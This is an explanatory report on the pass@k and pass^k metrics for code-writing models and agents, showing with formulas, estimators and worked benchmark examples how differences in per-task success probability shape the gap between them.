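# How differences in success rate between tasks determine the gap between pass@k and pass^k

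## Pass@k, pass^k and the success probability of a single task

Pass@k and pass^k are scores for an AI system that attempts the same task k times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k, read aloud as "pass hat k", is the chance that all of them do. Researchers report these scores mostly for large language models that write code and for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating software. Such systems can succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in the next, so a single run gives a poor estimate of either score.

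Suppose a developer runs an agent ten times on one task, such as fixing a bug, from the same starting point each time, and six runs succeed. A reasonable guess is that an attempt at this task has about a 60% chance of success. The true chance is the per-task success probability, p, defined as the chance that one attempt by a given system, in a fixed set-up, solves a given task. Ten runs only estimate p. A task with a p of 0.5 or 0.7 would also produce exactly six successes about one time in five.

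The same agent can get different results on the same task because a language model usually picks each token (a word or fragment of a word) partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. Even at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely token, repeated runs differ because rounding errors and the way servers group requests disturb the calculation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on a bug in Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens matched. After that, one run searched a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. So p can lie strictly between 0 and 1 even at temperature 0.

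### From one task to a benchmark

Take one task and assume for now that no attempt influences another. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and all k succeed with probability p^k. Hence, for a single task:

- pass@1 = p
- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

The caret in "pass^k" is only part of the name, although for a single task with success probability p, the score does equal p to the power k. With p = 0.6 and k = 3, pass@3 is 0.936 and pass^3 is 0.216. The gap between them, 0.72, is the chance that three attempts include at least one success and at least one failure. A task that the system always or never solves has no gap at any k.

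A benchmark's scores are averages over its tasks. Pass@1 is the average of p, written μ, pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass^k is the average of p^k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) includes three programming problems that can serve as a small benchmark. The paper's 12-billion-parameter model solved the first (add one to every number in a list) with probability 0.9, the second (sum the odd numbers in even positions) with probability 0.17, and the third (decode a string whose characters were rotated in groups of three) with probability 0.005. The other columns follow from the formulas.

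| Problem | p | pass@3 | pass^3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to each number | 0.900 | 0.999 | 0.729 | 0.270 |
| Sum odd numbers in even positions | 0.170 | 0.428 | 0.005 | 0.423 |
| Decode a rotated string | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| Average | 0.358 | 0.481 | 0.245 | 0.236 |

The middle problem contributes most of the gap. All three attempts at the hardest one nearly always fail, so its pass@3 and pass^3 are both close to zero and it contributes almost nothing.

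The rule in Milletarì and Kundu's *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) is to compute the metric for each task first and then average the results, because for k above 1, applying the same formula to the average success rate generally gives a different quantity.

### Where the two metrics came from

Researchers adopted pass@k and pass^k for different purposes, and each metric suits its purpose. Chen and colleagues wanted to evaluate OpenAI's Codex, an early model for writing Python. At the time, researchers often scored a generated program by how closely its text matched a reference solution, which penalises correct programs that are written differently. Chen and colleagues instead used pass@k, from Kulal and colleagues (2019), which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k generated programs passes the unit tests. On HumanEval, their set of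 164 hand-written problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

The second figure depends on having a way to pick out the working program. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of the best of k samples, chosen by an oracle that knows the tests. They found that Codex-S, a version with further training, solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample and 77.5% when the tests were used to choose among 100. Without the oracle, choosing the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability raised the rate from 37.7% to 44.5%, about a sixth of the improvement achieved with the tests.

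Failed programs in a sandbox can also be discarded without harm, whereas an agent that operates a computer may make a mistaken payment or delete a file. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) therefore objects to pass@k for such agents, because what matters is whether a single attempt works. The paper adds that when a benchmark's tasks never change, pass@k equals the expected score of an unreliable policy that stores one successful sequence of actions and later replays it blindly.

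Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, rather than at least one. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for customer-service agents, which have to handle the same kind of request correctly every time. In the benchmark, a language model plays the customer, the agent follows a written company policy, and the grader compares the final state of a database with the one correct outcome. The best agent tested, built on GPT-4o, succeeded in about 61% of attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. A shop that deployed it would care about the second number at least as much as the first, since successes in other runs don't help a customer who gets the wrong refund.

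### Estimating both from the same runs

In practice nobody knows p. What an evaluator has is n runs of a task, c of them successful. Putting c/n into the formulas in place of p looks natural but is biased for k above 1. The standard estimators count subsets of the runs instead. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, with C(n, k) = 0 when k exceeds n. Then, for one task:

- estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
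- estimate of pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Chen and colleagues introduced the first, and Yao and colleagues the second.

For the agent with six successes in ten runs and k = 3, there are C(10, 3) = 120 possible sets of three runs. Of these, C(4, 3) = 4 contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 4/120 = 29/30, or about 0.967. Another C(6, 3) = 20 contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 20/120 = 1/6, or about 0.167. The other 96 sets mix successes and failures, so the estimated gap is 96/120 = 0.8.

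The estimators are unbiased. Any particular set of k runs consists entirely of successes with probability p^k. The pass^k estimator is the average, over all such sets, of an indicator that is 1 when every run in the set succeeds, so its expected value is also p^k. Overlap between the sets affects the variance of this average but not its expected value. Chen and colleagues prove the pass@k version by algebra. The count c has a binomial distribution, and the identity C(n, c) · C(n − c, k) = C(n, k) · C(n − k, c) lets them pull the factor (1 − p)^k out of the sum over c. The remaining sum is 1 because it adds up all the probabilities of a binomial distribution with n − k runs.

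Individual estimates can be wrong even when the estimator is unbiased. If p is 0.6, the true pass^3 is 0.216, but six successes in ten attempts give an estimate of 0.167, five give 0.083 and seven give 0.292. The average estimate over all possible counts, weighted by how often each occurs, is exactly 0.216.

For a benchmark, the evaluator averages the estimates over tasks. The number of runs n has to be at least k, and preferably larger, because pass@k estimated from exactly k samples can have high variance. Chen and colleagues used 200 samples per problem for k up to 100. When n equals k, the estimators reduce to plain counting. *Bank-World* (2026) reports eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, a Gemini model never fully passed 6 tasks and passed the other 19 in only some attempts, so its pass@8 is 76% and its pass^8 is 0. A Claude Opus model in the same setting had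 8 tasks with no pass, 11 with mixed results and 6 with eight passes, so its pass@8 is lower than Gemini's, at 68%, but its pass^8 is higher, at 24%. The gap between the two metrics is 76 percentage points for Gemini and 44 for Opus, which equals each model's share of tasks with mixed results (19 and 11 out of 25).

### Two assumptions that share a name

People who work with these metrics use the word "independence" for two assumptions, and a good deal of confusion follows from running them together.

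The definitions above assume that attempts are independent given the task, meaning that once the task is fixed, the result of one attempt carries no information about the next. *Bank-World* notes that reading pass^k as the chance that k fresh attempts all succeed requires this assumption and an unchanged configuration. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, point out that the assumption also follows from a condition that sounds weaker, namely that the order of attempts in an infinite sequence carries no information. This is de Finetti's theorem, and the implication fails for finite sequences. *UpSkill* (2026) warns that the assumption can fail, for instance when near-deterministic sampling produces strongly correlated attempts.

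The other assumption, that every attempt at every task has the same chance of success, is much stronger. People make it, often without noticing, when they compute 1 − (1 − μ)^k or μ^k from the benchmark average μ. This report calls either calculation the pooled formula. The notation in the literature can lead readers to it. For example, the appendix of Chen and colleagues' paper uses the expression 1 − (1 − pass@1)^k, where "pass@1" means the p of one problem. A reader who takes pass@1 in its more usual sense, as a benchmark average, will read this as the pooled formula.

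The pooled formula can be wrong even when attempts are independent given the task, as an example from Milletarì and Kundu shows. A population has two tasks. An evaluator draws the first with probability 0.75, and the agent solves it with p = 0.2. The evaluator draws the second with probability 0.25, and the agent solves it with p = 0.8. The average success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. If the evaluator draws a task without seeing which one it is and the agent's first attempt succeeds, the chance that the task is the easy one rises from 0.25 to (0.25 × 0.8)/0.35, or about 0.57. The chance that a second attempt at the same task succeeds then rises from 0.35 to about 0.54. If the first attempt had failed, the chance that the second succeeds would have dropped to about 0.25.

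The agent has no memory of the first attempt when it makes the second. The two results are correlated only because they share a task of unknown difficulty, so an observer who already knew the task's success probability p would not revise it after seeing the first result. Milletarì and Kundu derive that the covariance between two attempts at the same randomly drawn task equals the variance of p between tasks, σ², which is 0.0675 here. A second attempt succeeds after a first success with probability μ + σ²/μ, where μ is the mean of p. In this case that is 0.35 + 0.0675/0.35, again about 0.54.

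The pooled formula is correct for every k only when σ² is zero, so that every task has the same p and attempts across the benchmark behave like tosses of a single coin. In the example, the formula gives a pass^2 of 0.12, but the true value is 0.19. Cleaner restarts and fresh random seeds, the usual fixes for "non-independent" attempts, would not reduce this error.

### What p depends on

The success probability p depends on both the task and the system attempting it, so it does not measure the task's difficulty alone. The system includes far more than the model. Singh and Singh call p "operational", meaning that an evaluator who changes the resource limit, the code that extracts the answer or the scoring rule measures a different p.

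The scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and returns the results, can matter as much as the model. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the coding model Devstral-2 ten times on each of the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The model succeeded in 63.5% of attempts with a minimal scaffold of their own, but in only 34.9% with another scaffold, R2E-Gym, at the same temperature. Changing the prompt can also change p, by an amount that depends on the task and the model. When Yao and colleagues removed the company policy from the agent's instructions, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the retail tasks, where common sense covers most of the rules. A weaker model, GPT-3.5, hardly changed on the airline tasks (10.8% to 9.6%), apparently because it could not make use of the policy.

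Faults in the task or the grader also affect p. Yao and colleagues read 40 failed GPT-4o runs and traced four to typos or ambiguities in the instructions for the simulated customer. Their grader can also inflate p. It checks the final database and the information in the agent's replies, so an agent that breaks the policy by issuing a refund without first asking the customer to confirm can still count as successful.

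Chen and colleagues found that the best sampling temperature depends on k. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since more varied samples make at least one success more likely. They therefore plotted the two metrics against model size at different temperatures. That is a fair way to show the best a model can do at each k, but the success probability p of every task differs between the two temperatures, so subtracting one curve from the other does not give the effect of 99 extra attempts.

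## Why the average success rate does not fix either metric

Suppose an agent is tested on two benchmarks. On the even benchmark, every task has a success probability p of 0.5. On the two-group benchmark, p is 0.9 for half the tasks and 0.1 for the other half. The agent's pass@1 is 0.5 on both benchmarks, but its pass@3 and pass^3 differ widely between them.

| Benchmark | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 | Gap |
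|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.500 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.750 |
| Two-group | 0.500 | 0.635 | 0.365 | 0.270 |

The pooled formula uses only the average success rate, so it gives a pass@3 of 0.875 and a pass^3 of 0.125 for both benchmarks. On the two-group benchmark, it overstates pass@3 by 24 percentage points and understates pass^3 by the same amount.

*The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) works through this mixture for an agent that retries a task after each failure and stops at the first success. The first attempt fails on half of all tasks, and 90% of those failures are on hard tasks. A second attempt, made only on the failed tasks, therefore succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and pass@2 is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.59. On the even benchmark, the failed tasks are no harder than the others, so the second attempt still succeeds half the time and pass@2 is 0.75.

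Each further failed attempt raises the share of hard tasks among those still unsolved. If p has mean m and variance v across the unsolved tasks, Huang shows that one more failure lowers the mean to m − v/(1 − m). In this example, the mean falls to 0.5 − 0.16/0.5 = 0.18 after the first failure and to about 0.11 after the second, when nearly 99% of the unsolved tasks are hard.

A task that has been solved once is more likely to be an easy one, so on the two-group benchmark the chance of success rises from 0.5 on the first attempt to 0.82 after one success and 0.89 after two. Multiplying these three probabilities gives a pass^3 of 0.365. On the even benchmark the chance stays at 0.5 on every attempt, so pass^3 is 0.125.

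### Jensen's inequality

For k ≥ 2, the pooled formula overestimates pass@k and underestimates pass^k on every benchmark whose tasks differ in p. The curve of 1 − (1 − p)^k against p rises steeply at first and then flattens, so a straight line between any two points on it lies below the curve. For a benchmark of two tasks, the true pass@k is the height of the midpoint of the line between their points. The pooled formula gives the height of the curve at the same average p, which is larger. The curve for p^k bends the other way, so the line lies above it and the pooled value is too small.

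Jensen's inequality extends this to any number of tasks. It states that the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average, and that the reverse holds for a convex function. The second derivative of 1 − (1 − p)^k is −k(k − 1)(1 − p)^(k−2), which is never positive, and that of p^k is k(k − 1)p^(k−2), which is never negative. Therefore:

- pass@k ≤ 1 − (1 − μ)^k
- pass^k ≥ μ^k

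For k of 2 or more, equality holds only when every task has the same p.

The error can be large even when the success rates per attempt are tiny. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) compares a problem that a model solves with probability 0.01 per attempt and one that it solves with probability 0.0001. In 256 attempts, the model solves the first at least once with probability 0.92 and the second with probability 0.025. Pass@256 for the pair is therefore about 0.47, but the pooled formula gives 0.73 when applied to their average p of about 0.005.

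*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves both inequalities for attempts that share a hidden condition, such as the difficulty of the task, a prompt template or the state of a cache. It suggests using the excess of pass^k over μ^k as a quick test for hidden correlation between attempts. But on a benchmark, differences in p between tasks are enough to produce an excess. The two-group benchmark has an excess of 0.24 at k = 3, even though its attempts are independent given the task. To look for leaks between runs, an evaluator would have to study one task at a time.

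Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, discuss models that improve at pass@1 but get worse at pass@k for large k after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They suggest that training polarises the success probabilities, pushing some towards certainty and lowering others, and that this raises pass@1 and lowers pass@k. Moving probabilities apart by equal amounts does lower pass@k, by Jensen's inequality, because pass@k is a concave function of the success probability. But it leaves pass@1 unchanged, because pass@1 is the average of those probabilities. If pass@1 rises, the gains on some problems must outweigh the losses on others.

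### How far the metrics can move at a given average

Jensen's inequality supplies one limit for each metric. The other comes from the fact that, for a single task, 1 − (1 − p)^k is at least p and p^k is at most p. Averaging over tasks gives the full range:

- μ ≤ pass@k ≤ 1 − (1 − μ)^k
- μ^k ≤ pass^k ≤ μ

A benchmark on which all tasks are equally hard has the highest possible pass@k and the lowest possible pass^k. At the other extreme, every task has a p of exactly 0 or 1. Further attempts then change nothing, and both metrics equal μ at every k. (A benchmark of 20 tasks can reach this extreme only if its average is a multiple of 0.05.)

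*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the two extremes with two imaginary models. Model A solves every problem with probability 0.5, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. As k grows, pass@k climbs towards 1 for model A but stays at 0.5 for model B.

The range is wide at values of μ and k that people use. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* imagines a financial firm that has measured a pass@1 of 0.72 for a refund agent and tracks pass^5. With that average, pass^5 could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.72, and pass@5 anywhere from 0.72 to 0.998. If pass^5 were 0.19, about four in five refund requests would fail at least once in five attempts. The agent would reach 0.72 only if it handled 72% of the requests correctly every time and the rest never.

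For each threshold τ between 0 and 1, a curve that Dragoi and colleagues call Cover@τ gives the fraction of tasks whose p is at least τ. The area under the curve is pass@1, the average success rate, so curves with different shapes can have the same average. Pass@k is the same area with each threshold weighted by k(1 − τ)^(k−1), so low thresholds count most. The same derivation gives pass^k with the weight kτ^(k−1), which favours high thresholds.

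On the even benchmark, the curve is 1 up to τ = 0.5 and 0 beyond it. On the two-group benchmark, it is 1 up to 0.1, 0.5 from there to 0.9, and 0 beyond. The area under each curve is 0.5. The two-group benchmark has 0.2 less area than the even benchmark between thresholds 0.1 and 0.5, and 0.2 more between 0.5 and 0.9. Pass@1 weights these two ranges equally, so it is the same on both benchmarks. Pass@3 is lower on the two-group benchmark because it gives more weight to the lower range, and pass^3 is higher because it gives more weight to the upper range.

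### Two attempts: the exact role of the spread

At k = 2 the dependence on the distribution reduces to one number. Pass^2 is the average of p², and by the definition of variance the average of p² is μ² + σ², where σ² is the spread. Pass@2 is the average of 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p². Hence:

- pass^2 = μ² + σ²
- pass@2 = 2μ − μ² − σ²
- gap = 2[μ(1 − μ) − σ²]

Pass@2 and pass^2 always add up to 2μ, so any variance in success rate between tasks lowers pass@2 and raises pass^2 by the same amount. In the two-group benchmark, each task's p is 0.4 from the average, so the variance is 0.4² = 0.16. This raises pass^2 from 0.25 to 0.41 and lowers pass@2 from 0.75 to 0.59, which leaves a gap of 0.18. The even benchmark has no variance, so its gap is 0.5.

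The same variance determines how much retries raise the cost per solved task. Huang assumes that every attempt costs the same and that the agent stops once it succeeds. With a limit of two attempts, the agent makes an average of 1.5 attempts per task on both benchmarks. The cost per solved task stays at 1.5/0.75 = 2 attempts on the even benchmark but rises to 1.5/0.59, or about 2.54, on the two-group benchmark. In general, allowing a second attempt multiplies this cost by 1 + σ²/pass@2. If the agent succeeds at all, retries raise the cost per solved task if and only if p differs between tasks, whatever the cap on attempts.

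The expression for the gap has a simpler reading. Pick a task at random, let the agent attempt it once, and record 1 for success and 0 for failure. The variance of this record is μ(1 − μ), whatever the distribution of p. The law of total variance splits it into a part that comes from differences between tasks and a part that comes from chance within a task:

μ(1 − μ) = σ² + average of p(1 − p)

The last term is the run-to-run variance. Milletarì and Kundu use this split to compute error bars, because more runs per task reduce only the uncertainty from the run-to-run part. Subtracting σ² from μ(1 − μ) leaves the run-to-run variance, so the gap at k = 2 is exactly twice that variance. This also follows directly from the fact that two attempts at a task give different results with probability 2p(1 − p).

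The average success rate determines the total variance, but how that total splits into spread between tasks and run-to-run variance depends on the distribution of success rates. With an average of 0.5, the total is 0.25. On the even benchmark, all of it is run-to-run variance. On the two-group benchmark, 0.16 is spread and 0.09 is run-to-run variance. If half the tasks have a p of 0 and half a p of 1, all of it is spread.

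*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. It gives the example of two evaluations with 73% accuracy, one with an intraclass correlation of 0.66 and the other with 0.30. The total variance is 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.197 in both, so the run-to-run variance is 0.067 in the first and 0.138 in the second. The gap between pass@2 and pass^2 is twice the run-to-run variance, so it is 0.13 in the first and 0.28 in the second, although the two agents would tie on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy.

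Mustahsan and colleagues say a low intraclass correlation can mean either that the agent is inconsistent or that the tasks vary too little in difficulty. For pass-or-fail scores with a given average, these describe the same fact. The average fixes the total variance, so lower variance between tasks means higher variance between runs of the same task.

### Three attempts and four

For a single task at k = 3, the gap is 1 − (1 − p)³ − p³, which simplifies to 3p(1 − p). Since p(1 − p) is the task's run-to-run variance, the average gap across tasks is exactly three times the average run-to-run variance. For the two benchmarks in the first table, the average gaps are 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 and 3 × 0.09 = 0.27.

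The gap between pass@k and pass^k is always one and a half times as large at k = 3 as at k = 2. The gap is the chance that k attempts at a task include both a success and a failure. When three attempts include both, exactly two of the three possible pairs do too, so the chance for a random pair is two thirds of the chance for three attempts. The same argument applies to recorded runs, so the unbiased estimates have this ratio whenever an evaluator computes them from the same set of runs. Readers can use the ratio to check a results table that reports pass@2, pass^2, pass@3 and pass^3, allowing for rounding.

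From k = 4, the average success rate μ and the spread σ² no longer determine the gap. Write s for p(1 − p). Then p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2s, and squaring both sides gives p⁴ + (1 − p)⁴ = 1 − 4s + 2s². The gap for one task is therefore 4s − 2s², and the benchmark's gap is the average of this over tasks. The average of s is the run-to-run variance, which μ and σ² determine, but the average of s² also depends on how that variance is distributed over tasks. If most of it comes from a few tasks, the average of s² is larger and the gap is smaller than if every task contributes equally.

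A three-group benchmark shows the difference. In it, 32% of tasks have a p of 0, 32% have a p of 1, and 36% have a p of 0.5. Its average is 0.5 and its spread is 0.16, the same as on the two-group benchmark. The table gives the gaps for both, for the even benchmark, and for a wider two-group benchmark whose tasks have a p of 0.92 or 0.08.

| Benchmark | Spread σ² | Gap, k = 2 | Gap, k = 3 | Gap, k = 4 | Gap, k = 10 |
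|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even (all 0.5) | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.875 | 0.998 |
| Two-group (0.9 and 0.1) | 0.160 | 0.180 | 0.270 | 0.344 | 0.651 |
| Three-group (0, 0.5 and 1) | 0.160 | 0.180 | 0.270 | 0.315 | 0.359 |
| Wider two-group (0.92 and 0.08) | 0.176 | 0.147 | 0.221 | 0.284 | 0.566 |

With three runs per task, an evaluator could not tell the two-group benchmark from the three-group benchmark by their scores. In this symmetric case, both have a pass@3 of 0.635 and a pass^3 of 0.365. With ten attempts, the gap is 0.65 on the two-group benchmark and 0.36 on the three-group benchmark. The three-group gap can never exceed 0.36 because only 36% of the tasks can produce mixed results. The two-group gap continues to grow towards 1 because all of its tasks can.

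### Why spread narrows the gap

For k = 2 and k = 3, the formulas already show that a larger variance means a smaller gap at the same average. A more general result holds for every k from 2 up. The gap for one task is

g(p) = 1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

and its second derivative is −k(k − 1)[p^(k−2) + (1 − p)^(k−2)]. The bracket is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so g is strictly concave. Jensen's inequality then gives

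gap ≤ 1 − μ^k − (1 − μ)^k

with equality only when every task has the same p. For any average strictly between 0 and 1, the widest possible gap therefore belongs to the benchmark with no differences between tasks at all. The narrowest possible gap is zero. Since g is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and positive everywhere between them, a benchmark has no gap only if every p is exactly 0 or 1.

Concavity also covers the cases between these extremes. If the success probabilities of two tasks move apart by equal amounts, their average stays the same but the average gap shrinks. Because the slope of a concave curve falls as p increases, raising the higher p adds less to the total gap than lowering the lower p by the same amount removes. For example, two tasks with p of 0.4 and 0.6 have an average gap of 0.72 at k = 3. Moving them to 0.3 and 0.7 reduces it to 0.63.

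This result applies when tasks' success rates move apart, which a higher variance does not guarantee. In the last two rows of the table, the wider two-group benchmark has more variance than the three-group benchmark and a smaller gap at k = 2, 3 and 4, but a larger gap at k = 10 (0.57 against 0.36). The result does not cover this pair because turning the three-group benchmark into the wider two-group one would require moving its tasks at 0 and 1 inwards. For two benchmarks with the same average, a higher variance reliably means a narrower gap at k = 2 and k = 3, but it may not at larger k.

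### Does uneven difficulty widen the gap?

At a fixed average success rate, a mix of easy and hard tasks narrows the gap between pass@k and pass^k, as the previous proof shows, so it doesn't explain a wide gap. An easy task raises both metrics, and a hard task lowers both. Only a task that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails can count towards pass@k and not towards pass^k.

Two published interpretations of the gap avoid this mistake. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, interprets a large gap to mean that a model can complete a task sometimes but not consistently. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that success depends heavily on chance exploration when pass^k is low relative to pass@k. Both interpretations concern what happens when an agent repeats the same task, which is the source of the gap, and neither depends on differences between tasks.

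The claim can be true when the average changes. Suppose an agent always solves every task in a benchmark, and a developer then makes half of the tasks harder, so that the agent solves those with probability 0.5. The benchmark is now more uneven, and the gap at k = 3 has risen from 0 to 0.375. The spread rose from 0 to 0.0625, but the average also fell from 1 to 0.75, which raised μ(1 − μ) from 0 to 0.1875. Two thirds of that 0.1875 is run-to-run variance. If the agent instead solved every task with probability 0.75, the average would be the same but the gap would be wider, at 0.56.

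Now suppose the harder tasks become impossible for the agent. The benchmark is then as uneven as its average of 0.5 allows, with a spread of 0.25, yet the gap stays at zero. The gap widened in the first case because half of the tasks went from having a certain outcome to being solved only some of the time. The success rates also became more uneven, but that did not cause the wider gap.

Measured scores can show the same pattern. Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each of the 26 hardest questions of GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use. The spread between questions was 0.019 for GPT-4o and 0.160 for GPT-5. Their figures imply that the gap at k = 2 was also larger for GPT-5, at about 0.19 against 0.09. GPT-4o was correct on 6.6% of attempts and GPT-5 on 44.2%, so the total variance μ(1 − μ) was four times as large for GPT-5, which allowed both a larger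 spread and a larger gap.

The intraclass correlation also rose, from 0.30 for GPT-4o to 0.63 for GPT-5, and Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 was more consistent. GPT-5's run-to-run variance was a smaller share of its total variance, but it was about twice as high in absolute terms. Two attempts by GPT-5 at the same question disagreed more often than two by GPT-4o, because GPT-4o nearly always failed. A user who wants to know how often a repeated request will give a different result needs the absolute variance.

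### Recovering pass@k from pass^k

Although the average does not determine pass@k, the values of pass^1, pass^2 and so on up to pass^k together do. The link is the principle of inclusion and exclusion. To find the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, add the chances that each one succeeds. This counts every case with two successes twice, so subtract the chance that both succeed for each of the three pairs. A case with three successes has now been added three times and subtracted three times, so add it back once:

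pass@3 = 3 × pass^1 − 3 × pass^2 + pass^3

For any k, pass@k is the sum over j from 1 to k of (−1)^(j+1) × C(k, j) × pass^j. For k = 3, this gives 1.5 − 1.23 + 0.365 = 0.635 on the two-group benchmark and 1.5 − 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875 on the even benchmark. The formula also works with the two metrics swapped, so pass@1 through pass@k together determine pass^k.

Pass^1 and pass@1 both equal the average success rate μ, which gives only the first term of the formula for pass@k when k is larger than 1. At k = 2, readers can calculate pass@2 from μ and pass^2, because pass@2 = 2μ − pass^2. At k = 3, the formula is pass@3 = 3μ − 3pass^2 + pass^3, so readers cannot calculate pass@3 if an evaluator publishes only μ and pass^3.

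In practice the formula is useful only for small k, because its terms grow large and nearly cancel. At k = 10 it multiplies pass^5 by 252. If a results table rounds pass^5 to the nearest percentage point, the rounding alone can shift the computed pass@k by as much as 1.26, more than the whole range of a probability. An evaluator who has the success counts for each task can avoid this error by computing pass@k from those instead.

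## One average, several distributions: worked examples

The six benchmarks in the table below all have a pass@1 of 0.5, but their gaps at eight attempts range from almost 1 down to 0. On the first, every task has a success probability p of 0.5. On the second, p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The third follows Beta(0.5, 0.5), a U-shaped distribution with more tasks near 0 and 1 than in the middle. The fourth and fifth each consist of two equal-sized groups of tasks. On the sixth, the agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half. The second column gives the share of the total variance, μ(1 − μ), that comes from differences between tasks.

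| Benchmark | Between-task share | pass@8 | pass^8 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks at 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.992 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.33 | 0.889 | 0.111 | 0.778 |
| U-shaped, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.804 | 0.196 | 0.607 |
| Two groups, 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.785 | 0.215 | 0.570 |
| Two groups, 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.539 | 0.461 | 0.077 |
| All tasks at 0 or 1 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000 |

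(The gaps come from unrounded scores, so two of them differ by 0.001 from the difference between the printed columns.)

The pooled formula gives all six benchmarks the scores in the first row. Its pass@8 is not close to correct for any of the other five, and its pass^8 is too low by a factor of 28 on the uniform benchmark and 128 on the last one.

In every row, pass@8 and pass^8 add up to 1 because each distribution is symmetric around 0.5. For every task with a success probability of p there is another with 1 − p, so across the benchmark, eight successes in a row (pass^8) are as common as eight failures in a row (1 − pass@8). The two need not add up to 1 on a benchmark with a different average or a lopsided distribution.

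### The Beta distribution

The Beta distribution is a family of curves for quantities that lie between 0 and 1, which makes it a natural choice for success probabilities. Two positive numbers, α and β, set the shape. The height of the curve at p is

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

where B(α, β), the Beta function, is the integral of the numerator from 0 to 1. Dividing by it makes the area under the curve equal to 1.

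With α = β = 1, both powers are zero and the curve is flat, which is the uniform distribution. When α is below 1, the curve rises steeply towards p = 0, and when β is below 1, it rises steeply towards p = 1. Beta(0.5, 0.5) rises at both ends. About 20% of its tasks have a p below 0.1 and 6% have a p below 0.01, and the same shares have a p above 0.9 and above 0.99. When α and β both exceed 1, the curve has a single hump.

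The average is α/(α + β), so any Beta with α = β has a pass@1 of 0.5. The sum α + β controls how tightly the probabilities cluster around the average, as Levi (2024) explains in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*. (Levi applies the Beta to failure probabilities, so α in that paper corresponds to β here.)

To find pass^k, average p^k over the distribution. Multiplying the curve by p^k only changes the exponent α − 1 to α + k − 1, and the integral of the new numerator is B(α + k, β) by definition. The same step with (1 − p)^k gives the chance that all k attempts fail. Hence:

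- pass^k = B(α + k, β) / B(α, β)
- pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses the formula for pass@k to study large numbers of attempts. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, give both formulas, along with a version that needs only multiplication:

pass^k = α/(α + β) × (α + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (α + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

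Each factor is the chance that the next attempt succeeds when all earlier attempts at the same task have succeeded. On the uniform benchmark, the factors for k = 8 are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, up to 8/9. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, so the product is 1/9, or 0.111. On the U-shaped benchmark, the factors are 1/2, 3/4, 5/6, up to 15/16, and their product is 0.196. After one success, a second follows with probability 2/3 on the uniform benchmark and 3/4 on the U-shaped one. Replacing α with β in the numerators gives the chance of k failures.

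The between-task share depends only on α + β. The run-to-run variance is the average of p(1 − p), which by the same method is B(α + 1, β + 1)/B(α, β) = αβ/[(α + β)(α + β + 1)]. The total variance μ(1 − μ) is αβ/(α + β)². Dividing the first by the second leaves (α + β)/(α + β + 1) as the run-to-run share, so the share between tasks is

1/(α + β + 1)

This gives 1/3 for the uniform benchmark and 1/2 for the U-shaped one. When the average is 0.5, nearly all tasks have success rates close to 0.5 if α + β is very large, as in the first row of the table, and close to 0 or 1 if α + β is close to zero, as in the last row.

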